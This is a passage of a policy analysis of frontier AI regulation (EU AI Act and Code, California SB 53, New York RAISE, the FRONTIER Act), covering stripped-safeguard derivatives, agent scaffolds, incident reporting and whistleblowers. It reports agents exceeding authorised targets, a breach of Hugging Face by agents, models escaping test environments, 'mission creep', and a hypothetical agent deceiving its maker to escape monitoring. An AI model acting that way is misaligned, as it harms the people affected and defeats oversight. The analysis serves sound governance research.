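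Publishing weights also has benefits, since outsiders can study and adapt a model without the developer's permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that a 2024 US government report concluded the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and respond as capabilities grew. The gap between open and closed models is narrowing, which makes building that capacity more urgent.

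The AI Act puts little responsibility on the sites that distribute derivatives. Under the guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider, and the host is not. Most people who upload a stripped model will have used too little computing power to become providers. The most direct control on the thousands of such models on Hugging Face is therefore the site's own content policy. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found many others still there in November.

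### Other regimes, contracts and liability

Company frameworks deal with derivatives mainly before release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed its tests of hostile fine-tuning and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The review is a good precedent, but it covers only one release.

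Government institutes can measure what an open model does, but they have no duty to track the versions that others make from it. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, the simulated company network, compared with step 11 for the best earlier open model and 28.5 for the strongest American models. A version trained specifically for hacking might get further. Its developer would not have to tell an institute about it, and an institute could test only a small fraction of published derivatives.

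California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but a company is a frontier developer under the law only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing to train a model. New York's definitions are nearly the same. The security firm is far below the threshold, so neither law applies to it. Both laws require a transparency report when a frontier developer releases a substantially modified model. This requirement might cover a version of Heron that its maker trains and hosts for a customer, but it would not cover one that the firm trains on its own computers.

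Contracts can fill part of the gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests licences that limit how customers may fine-tune a model and require them to pay any regulatory fine their breach causes. An open-source model with such limits could lose its exemptions from some of the Act's duties, because those exemptions require a licence that lets people modify the model freely. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemptions anyway, so Heron's maker would have none to lose. The limits would work reasonably well against a known security firm but would do little to stop an anonymous downloader.

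Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so could have to compensate people harmed by a defect. If courts agree, modifiers will have a reason to test their work even when the AI Act imposes no obligations on them. The victim would still have to trace the harm to the modification, so Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model to let investigators check whether it produces the same harmful output.

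### Should the test be compute or risk?

The Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that most developers could build on existing models without heavy regulation. This is a strong argument for the typical case. A hospital that trains a model on its own letters to write better summaries should not have to assess the risk of biological weapons. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and that the approach may change.

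But compute is a better guide to some changes than to others. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. The experiments on refusals suggest that safeguards are also easy to remove. A threshold may therefore catch a compute-intensive effort to make a model much more capable, but it will almost never catch the removal of its safeguards.

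Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule and add a short, structured risk check. If the check found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider even if it had used very little computing. They give the example of a chatbot trained on hate speech, which nobody would have to assess if the Act's duties stopped with the original developer. Their check would probably flag the security firm's version of Heron but not the hospital's. But the modifier would carry out the check itself and would have an incentive to find no major new risk. The result would also be harder to predict than under a numerical threshold alone, which matters to small firms without lawyers.

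Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in the model instead. One method scores the original and modified models on a few broad abilities and adds up the differences to get the distance between them. If Heron scored 5, 4, 4 and 3 on four abilities and the modified model scored 5, 4, 4 and 4, the distance would be 1. Regulators would treat the modified model as a separate model if the distance exceeded a limit they had chosen.

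Another method compares the two models' answers to individual questions and corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the models agreed 90% of the time and chance alone would produce 60% agreement, the similarity would be (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.75. The modified version would count as a new model if the score were low enough.

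They prefer the first method because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth, and they leave policymakers to set the limits. They acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and hence its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measures of tendencies to future work. The second method looks more useful for dangerous derivatives. A version of Heron that had lost only its refusals could have the same abilities as the original, in which case the first method would give a distance of zero. The second could detect the change if regulators chose questions that the original Heron refuses to answer.

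## Who assesses the agent built around a model?

When the hosting company puts the security firm's version of Heron into a scaffold in October, it doesn't change the weights, so no rule about modified models applies. But the resulting agent can do things the model can't do alone. Under the EU's Code, Heron's maker has to test for the agents it can foresee. The AI Act puts heavy duties on an agent's builder mainly when the use is high-risk. An agent that is neither foreseeable nor high-risk can go into use without anyone having assessed it as a whole.

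### How a scaffold changes what a model can do

A model only produces outputs such as text. In an agent, the scaffold runs any command in that text, such as one to list the files on a server. It then adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. After a few hundred rounds, the agent may have searched a network, written its own programs and corrected mistakes it made an hour earlier.

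The scaffold also controls which earlier text the model receives. A model can process only so much text at once, so on a long task the scaffold has to cut or summarise old messages. Many models produce private reasoning before they act, and the scaffold can keep that reasoning or discard it after each step.

The agent built around a model can greatly affect its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, runs it in two ways. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

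The setup can also change which model looks strongest. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists Astra at 100% and Fable at 97.72%.

For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows what happened when the model spent more or less effort on reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
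| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning generally raised scores on the standard setup but made almost no difference on the adapted one. With the lowest reasoning setting and a better memory, the model beat its best standard score by 34 points. The best adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. An evaluator who suspected that the standard test understated the model's ability and paid only for more reasoning would have missed most of the gap.

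OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* similarly attributes the low score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official setup. The setup discarded the model's reasoning and cut off old parts of the conversation, so the model struggled to learn as it played. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's official score as 7.8% and reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair.

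Both sides have a point, because they want to measure different things. Comparing models fairly requires the same setup for each one, while estimating danger requires the best setup a user could plausibly have. In Sol's case, OpenAI was already using the better memory features in its own products, so an outside evaluator who uses one simple scaffold for every model could badly underestimate some of them.

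Outsiders can build strong scaffolds too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score in the company's own open-source scaffold, compared with an official 30.16%. Strands ran the test itself, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. But if the result is even roughly right, a company that didn't make the model got far more out of it than the official test did.

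Other scaffolds help only with the task they were built for. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built scaffold, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

A model can extend its own scaffold. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. A list of the agent's tools made at the start of the game would have missed all of these programs.

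Breaking into a network, like playing these puzzle games, is a long task in which it helps to remember what has already failed, though a 30-point gain in the games does not imply an equal gain in hacking. In AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the computing limit, so a higher limit alone might have made it look more dangerous.

### What the model's maker has to test

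Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires evaluators to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and to match the scaffolds and tools the company expects people to use. If criminals would keep Heron's reasoning and let the model run for days, a test that discards the reasoning and stops after an hour does not meet this requirement.

The Code, in the version reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also requires the Model Report to explain the company's assumptions about how others will build the model into systems. The report must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with the risks of the fully elicited model. The AI Office could use the report to check whether Heron's maker had considered server-maintenance agents.

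A company's advertising could provide another check on its safety tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts the 99.9% score that OpenAI publicised for GPT-6 Astra with the model's 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup. A company wants a high score when it is selling a model, but a low score on hacking is more convenient in a safety assessment. If the company used a better scaffold for its advertising than for its safety tests, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why.

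A poor scaffold could also use up the safety margin, which for Heron was ten points on the hacking test. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by almost 30 points. If a poor scaffold lowered Heron's score by that much, the margin would cover only about a third of the error, and the maker could discover this only by building a better scaffold.

Measure 3.5 requires the maker to monitor Heron after release in the products the maker itself provides or uses. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models applies here too. The maker can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

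This access is probably the Code's best way to find scaffolds that the maker missed, because outsiders can bring their own. Its value depends on which evaluators the maker chooses. The maker must publish suitable criteria for choosing them, but it writes those criteria itself.

Measure 7.6 requires a model's maker to update the Model Report when changes such as new tools or integrations undermine the case for safety. More inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs, can also be a reason to update. The timing depends on who makes the change. If Heron's maker adds a tool that undermines the case, it must finish a full assessment before selling the new version. If the hosting company adds the same tool, the maker has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning about it, and the agent may have been running for months by then.

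The maker may also have to update the report when Heron itself hasn't changed, for example if a new development undermines earlier tests. If someone published a scaffold that tripled Heron's score on hacking, as the Strands scaffold appears to have done for Opus 5 on puzzles, the maker could hardly keep relying on its June results.

### When a stranger builds the agent

Developers can easily foresee some agents. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a customer who was putting the model into the coding agent Devin on launch day. A developer can ask such a customer about its scaffold before release and test the model in a similar one.

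Heron's maker has no such relationship with the hosting company. If the maker runs the model on its own servers, it may be able to read the commands the agent writes, but it can't see what those commands would destroy. If the hosting company runs the weights itself, the maker sees nothing. Either way, the maker may not know whether backups exist or whether a person approves deletions.

Those details can matter more than a small difference between models. Suppose the agent takes 200 steps a night and makes a destructive mistake in one step out of 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a night is

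1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

An evaluator who tested single steps and found 99.9% of them safe might reasonably call the model reliable. If a person checks the agent's commands and catches nine out of ten destructive mistakes, the chance that one gets through in a night falls to about 2%. The hosting company decides how many steps the agent takes and whether anyone checks them.

Good behaviour in the maker's tests is also uncertain evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes "mission creep", where the model takes on more than the user wanted, as common in the later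 GPT-6.2 Astra.

Mowshowitz also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra asked for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks. These observations come from different settings and, in OpenAI's case, a different version of the model. The hosting company therefore has good reason to test the agent on copies of its own servers, whatever the maker reports.

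To get information from builders, the Code requires signatories to tell the companies that use their models about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. The Code can't make the hosting company use them, though, and a report made after the data has gone would help only later customers.

### What the AI Act asks of the builder

The European Commission has published a preliminary view that the AI Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents" and that agents are not a separate category under the Act. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply.

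Being covered by the Act doesn't mean having many duties under it. The effect on the model's maker can be large, since the Commission says a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating it as a model with systemic risk. But most of the agent builder's duties depend on what the agent is for.

An agent that serves a high-risk purpose must have risk management, logs and human oversight before it goes into service. These duties would address much of what Heron's maker can't see. Other agents must still comply with the Act's bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, and may have to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Most systems face no other requirements under the Act. When it was first proposed, about 85% of AI systems were expected to face no requirements.

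The hosting company's agent could well be one of them. Critical infrastructure is among the Act's high-risk areas, but AI used there is high-risk only if it works as a safety component. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July, AI used solely for purposes such as automation, service efficiency or quality control is not a safety component if those purposes are unrelated to safety. The exception is AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

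The hosting company would probably describe its overnight search for faults as quality control. That description would be harder to defend if a hospital kept patient records on the servers. The agent's legal status could therefore depend on who the customers are and what they store, which the company may never have checked.

The omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. They had been due in August 2026 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because technical standards were late.

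On that timetable, even if the hosting company's agent were high-risk, it would start work about two months before the duties for listed uses began. Under the Act's original transition rule, most high-risk systems already in use when the duties began would be covered only after a significant modification. If the same rule applies to the later date, launching in October rather than in the new year could keep the agent outside those duties until it is significantly modified.

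The law requires the builder of a high-risk agent and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Two established companies can make such an agreement, but it is hard to see how a builder would get a signature from an anonymous person who had uploaded a modified model.

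The law also covers a builder who turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The builder becomes the provider, and the original provider must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may use its system for high-risk purposes. This protects a company that never wanted high-risk business, but a builder who ignores the statement has all of a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's help.

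### Other regimes, and many agents at once

Company frameworks address agents built by others mainly through testing, and several of the frameworks METR compared have no provisions for eliciting a model's full capabilities. A developer that wants to limit a customer's agent needs a contract and a way to check whether the customer complies.

Government institutes often test models as agents, as AISI did on Zero Energy. But they use their own scaffolds, and their agreements are with model developers, so they would have no particular reason to examine the hosting company's agent. The AI Office may learn more about agents in general, since one part of its recent call for technical help was for evaluating agents' safety and security.

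Building a scaffold involves no model training, so a company that only builds scaffolds never crosses the training-compute threshold in the California and New York laws, however capable its agents become.

Assurance regimes cover even less when agents from several companies work together. Suppose the hosting company's agent deletes old files because another company's backup agent has reported saving them. That night, the backup agent deletes its own copies because it expects the host to keep the originals. Each agent might pass its own tests, but the customer would still lose the data.

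None of the regimes makes anyone responsible for testing the pair, and under the AI Act the chain as a whole has no provider. The thresholds in company frameworks mostly describe what a single model can do or help a person do. The Code's examples of safeguards include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, shared protocols and tools for monitoring incidents, but a signatory can choose other safeguards.

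Agents also built on one another's work in this summer's incidents at OpenAI and AISI, but in each case a single organisation ran all the agents and could search their records. After the backup failure, each company would have only its own records.

### Can the maker foresee enough?

The Code assumes that a model's maker can foresee the systems built around its model well enough to assess the important risks. This is reasonable in practice because only a few companies make frontier models, and they have the computing power and specialists for serious tests, which thousands of builders lack. Some of the most useful parts of a scaffold are also general-purpose. GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from memory features that OpenAI designed, so OpenAI could test for it without knowing anything about a particular customer.

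The opposing view is that only the builder can assess the agent, because only the builder knows the whole system. The Strands result gives this some support, since an outsider may find a better scaffold than the official testers used. The hand-built scaffold's failure on an unfamiliar game adds to the maker's difficulty, because the maker can't test every combination of scaffold and task. Most importantly, the risk to the hosting company's customers depended on passwords and permissions that Heron's maker had never seen.

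The case for having the maker do the assessment is stronger for catastrophic misuse. The assessor has to estimate the worst that a capable person could do with Heron, and good elicitation can give at least a rough estimate without a list of customers. A builder would struggle to make that estimate, since few web-hosting companies employ anyone who can judge whether a model would help with a biological weapon.

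The case for having the builder assess the agent is much stronger for accidents. Heron's maker might correctly conclude in June that an agent with administrator passwords could wipe a server, but it couldn't say whether the hosting company's agent would. The hosting company could have got much closer to an answer, without any expertise in frontier AI, by running the agent on copies of its servers for a week. It could also have kept separate backups and required a person to approve deletions. The AI Act would not have required any of this unless the agent counted as high-risk and the high-risk duties had begun.

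## Does what one regime learns reach the others?

If the hosting company's agent wipes customers' data in October, none of these regimes requires the company to tell the AI Office or the American states. Those authorities would have to hear about it from Heron's maker, a customer or a journalist. Developers report a good deal about their own models, but each authority receives different information, and most have no duty to share it.

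### What each authority receives

| Information | Who receives it | How much it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | The AI Office | The full case for the model's safety, with test results and samples. Only national security law can justify redactions. |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services and, from 2027, New York's AI office | A summary, normally every three months |
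| Institutes' test results | The developer and the institute's own government | Whatever the institute records. The public sees only what it publishes. |
| System cards and published summaries | Everyone | A short legal minimum, plus what the company chooses to add |

The AI Office receives by far the most information. The Code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, calls for signatories to report developments that could change how the AI Office should think about risk in general, such as a new way to improve models or written reasoning that is harder to follow. If Heron's reasoning became hard to read, the British institute would want to know before relying on that reasoning in a test, but the Code requires Heron's maker to tell only the AI Office.

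The Code lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from their public summaries, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards. SB 53 also allows redactions, but according to the text in AGORA, the company must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers in California can therefore usually see that something is missing, and the state could later try to obtain it.

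### One breach, several deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 November 2027, Heron's maker discovers that one of its own agents, built on Heron, has broken into a hospital network in Lyon without being told to. The agent copied the staff records but caused no injuries.

Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the AI Office should hear by Saturday 6 November. New York's RAISE Act, which will be in force by then, allows 72 hours, which would end at 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 November. California allows 15 days, which would end on Tuesday 16 November. The voluntary commitments set no deadline.

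The state deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", however, and this break-in probably isn't one. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

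New York took most of its definitions from California, so the table assumes that its list is the same.

| What the maker discovers on Monday | The Code | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied staff records. | Saturday 6 November | No report | No report |
| It also disabled ward equipment, and a patient died. | Saturday 6 November, or Wednesday 3 November if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | Thursday 4 November | Tuesday 16 November |
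| A filter stopped it before it got in. | No incident report | No report | No report |
| It got nowhere near the hospital, but deceived its maker to escape monitoring and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. | No fixed deadline, but perhaps an updated Model Report | Thursday 4 November | Tuesday 16 November |

The rules differ most on serious events that haven't yet hurt anyone. If thieves had copied Heron's weights but not yet used them, the maker would have five days to tell the AI Office and no duty to tell California. Yet a warning would be most useful then, while hospitals and banks still had time to prepare.

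Both states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that most critical incidents qualify only after harm has occurred. If the agent had taken control of the ward equipment but not yet disabled it, the 24-hour rule might not apply. The Code's shortest deadline is two days, for incidents involving critical infrastructure. The limit is ten days for a death that involves neither a cyber breach nor critical infrastructure, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

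### When the clock starts

The Code's deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to trace a breach gets more time. After Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI took four days to trace it to OpenAI's own agents. If the Code applied, OpenAI's five-day deadline started only once it had made that connection.

New York's deadline is harder to delay. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so Heron's maker couldn't gain time by postponing its official conclusion.

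The reports also differ. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the incident involved internal use. California requires the same four things. The Code's first report must also identify the victims, trace the chain of events and recommend what the authorities should do. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. In both states, sending more information later is optional.

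### Near misses and tests

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company doesn't have to file an incident report for a near miss, but it may have to update its Model Report, even if the near miss involved another company's similar model. The rule is sensible, but it works only if companies hear about one another's near misses, and the Code doesn't require them to tell each other.

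The Code requires companies to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, which would include testing, but the dispute over the AI Act's research exclusion makes it unclear how far that duty applies before release. SB 53 has no general exclusion for tests, but its definition of a reportable incident is a difficulty. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

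OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had reason to look cooperative after an embarrassing breach, but its request also suggests that broader reporting would not be too burdensome.

California must publish its first annual report on critical incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report could be nearly empty, even though the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. A legislator who saw only the annual count could conclude that there were few incidents in 2026.

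### Why information stays where it arrives

Trade secrets are the most common legal obstacle. SB 53 allows officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. They aren't given permission to send the reports to foreign governments or other states, or to share the quarterly summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. New York's office may send both incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities", which could include California and perhaps Brussels, but it doesn't have to send anything.

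Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects confidential information that the AI Office receives. It allows the Commission to exchange this information with foreign regulators if the two sides have an arrangement that protects it well enough. The British and American institutes are not regulators, so the AI Office might not be able to send them a Model Report even under such an arrangement. New York's office is closer to being a regulator because it can make rules.

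National security restrictions can keep information from reaching any civilian regulator. If a classified test at the American centre reveals a weakness in a model, the developer may be unable to tell the AI Office about it. Officials in Brussels might then not know whether the information missing from the Model Report is trivial or concerns the most dangerous thing about the model.

Contracts with evaluators create a similar problem. The Code requires signatories to include outside evaluators' reports in the Model Report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Evaluators also decide whether to publish their findings, which protects them from companies that quote selectively but can also keep a worrying result out of the Model Report. The Code does let evaluators tell the AI Office directly how much access and how many resources they had, so the British institute could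 report it if it got four days with Heron but needed twenty.

Even when authorities are allowed to share information, their categories don't match. A large manipulation campaign could count as a systemic risk in the EU but not be reportable in California. If the AI Office counted 30 serious incidents in a year and California counted two, nobody could tell from those numbers whether companies had hidden incidents from California or the definitions explained the whole difference.

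### The channels that exist

The British and American institutes have the best-developed channel for sharing what they learn. Their governments signed a memorandum on joint testing in 2024, and the institutes have since worked on the same models, including Kimi K3. They have clearly shared findings about particular models. How much more they share will depend partly on what happens to the American centre.

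The European Commission joined both countries in founding the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. The network's joint exercises have mostly compared ways of testing models. These comparisons help each institute test better, but the AI Office doesn't learn from them what the British institute found in an unreleased model.

No published agreement appears to let the AI Office exchange confidential reports with either institute or with an American state. The states can send information to the federal government, but their laws don't require it to send any back. AEI counts three states that have enacted incident reporting, most recently Illinois, so a developer may soon have to report the same event to three state governments that have no duty to compare the reports.

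A federal reporting rule could even leave California with less information. Both state laws allow officials to accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of compliance with their own. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each report when they file it federally, but SB 53 has no such requirement. If California accepted the federal rule and the federal government did not share the reports, the state would lose information it would have received under its own law.

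For now, findings pass between the regimes mainly through developers, so a company that wants to hide a finding controls most of the ways the finding could reach other regimes. If the British institute finds in May that Heron is good at attacking hospital systems, it tells the developer. The AI Office may read the finding in June, in a Model Report that the developer wrote. California may learn only that outside evaluators took part.

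Authorities can also demand information, as California and the Commission have done with OpenAI, but they have to know what to ask about. Anyone can help by reporting a critical incident through the confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The hospital in Lyon could do so if it knew that an AI model had been involved.

### Employees as a source

Employees can report what their company leaves out, and SB 53 protects them in two tiers. According to LawAI, it protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, including a failure to report an incident or a misleading statement about risk. Only "covered employees", whose work concerns the risk of critical incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

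It is unclear who is covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" seems too strong, because the protection for reporting breaches of SB 53 is new and broad. But an engineer who isn't sure of being covered may reasonably decide not to report a problem.

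SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often use them to look for dangerous behaviour. If someone at Irregular had noticed that Anthropic's test network was open to the internet and reported it to the state, the law would not have protected that person from losing the work.

The high threshold for catastrophic risk limits the protection further. LawAI notes that a covered employee who expects 49 deaths isn't protected for raising that concern unless the company has also broken a law. The narrow definition of an incident adds to the problem, because a company doesn't have to report the theft of its weights if nobody is hurt. An employee who reveals such an unreported theft therefore isn't revealing a violation of the reporting rule, and would have to show a reasonable belief in a catastrophic danger to be protected.

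The penalties for retaliation are also small. California can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. Lawsuits are probably a better deterrent. Once a covered employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

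RAISE has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law still protects workers. LawAI describes that law as broader than California's because it covers contractors and dangers that involve no legal violation. Significant danger to even one person can be enough for protection to apply. The older law could protect someone who tests Heron on a short contract in New York better than anything in SB 53.

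The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive also protects whistleblowers' family members, which could matter in an industry where couples often work for rival developers. In November 2025, the Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports to the AI Office. The Code nominally goes further by treating a promise not to punish anyone who informs the authorities about systemic risks as a sign of a healthy company. But the promise is only one example on a list of possible signs, and a signatory can choose others.

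Whistleblowers' reports don't easily reach other regimes either. SB 53 protects covered employees who go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list foreign regulators. If one of Heron's engineers in California discovered that the maker had misled the EU's AI Office, the engineer would be safer telling the Attorney General, who might have no power to act, than telling the AI Office, which would have that power.

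### How much could regulators safely share?

There are good reasons not to send everything to everyone. The random samples in a Model Report might include working attack code from a hacking test. A competitor would love to read the company's plans for improving the model. Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each authority had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report in a given year, sending it to six of them instead of one would raise the chance of a leak from 2% to

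1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 11%.

Wide sharing could also make companies less candid. A company that expects its report to Brussels to be used in a California lawsuit will ask its lawyers to write it. California's Attorney General can sue over breaches of SB 53, and New York's office must consider passing incident reports to its own Attorney General. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but an American court doesn't have to follow the Code.

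These arguments are strong for full Model Reports but much weaker for warnings. After the break-in at Lyon, the AI Office could tell the British institute and the two states which model was involved, when the break-in happened, what kind of target the agent entered and what the maker recommends authorities do. The Code already requires the maker to supply all of this in its first report. The AI Office could leave out the hospital's name, the commands the agent used and the maker's account of how its safeguards failed. An attacker would learn little from this notice, but the British institute could look for the same behaviour in other developers' models, and California could ask the maker why it had not told the state about the break-in.

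## Which proposals would close the gaps, and what would each cost?

Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed four main repairs: regulate the developer instead of each model, tie duties to what a model can do or reach, require independent audits, and let regimes use one another's evidence. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) combines parts of all four. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July as a much shorter successor to their June draft, and the House sent it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that committees cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it becomes law first.

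### Regulate the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Duties would start when a company became large enough and would apply to all its work on frontier models, from training to release.

Thresholds aimed at models go out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after the main training run. Thresholds written before these models appeared would have missed them, even though they were plainly at the frontier. A future model that kept learning while people used it would be even harder to regulate, since it would have no final version to assess.

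This approach would help most with internal use and testing. Heron's maker would already have duties in March, when its engineers start using the model, and nobody would have to decide whether Heron had been placed on the market. California and New York partly follow this approach, because their framework duties apply to companies above a revenue threshold and mention internal use. The European Union would probably have to amend the AI Act, because Commission guidance on the research exemptions can't change whom the Act covers.

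The FRONTIER Act would go further than the states. It still uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, but it sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, counting affiliates. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

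Heron's maker might escape the bill's top tier. If its revenue over three years was $0.5 billion, $1.2 billion and $2 billion, a total of $3.7 billion, the bill's most demanding checks would not apply to Heron however capable it was. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, supports the bill but points out a similar loophole for a research venture that spends well over $10 billion before it earns anything. King would put a company in the top tier if it passed either the revenue or the spending threshold. That would cover the research venture, and also Heron's maker if it had spent $10 billion.

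A company's size is a crude measure of danger because a small firm can do a lot of harm with someone else's model. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defends the focus on spending as a way to spare start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). His argument is a good one for companies far from the frontier, but the focus on spending leaves the security firm and the hosting company without duties. An emergency order against Heron would extend to fine-tuned versions of it, but would bind the security firm only if the firm knew of the order and was acting together with Heron's maker.

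### Tie duties to abilities and access

Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes another option, in which duties could begin when a company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls the activity. Duties could also be triggered by a test result, such as one showing skill at deception, or by a pattern of worrying incidents.

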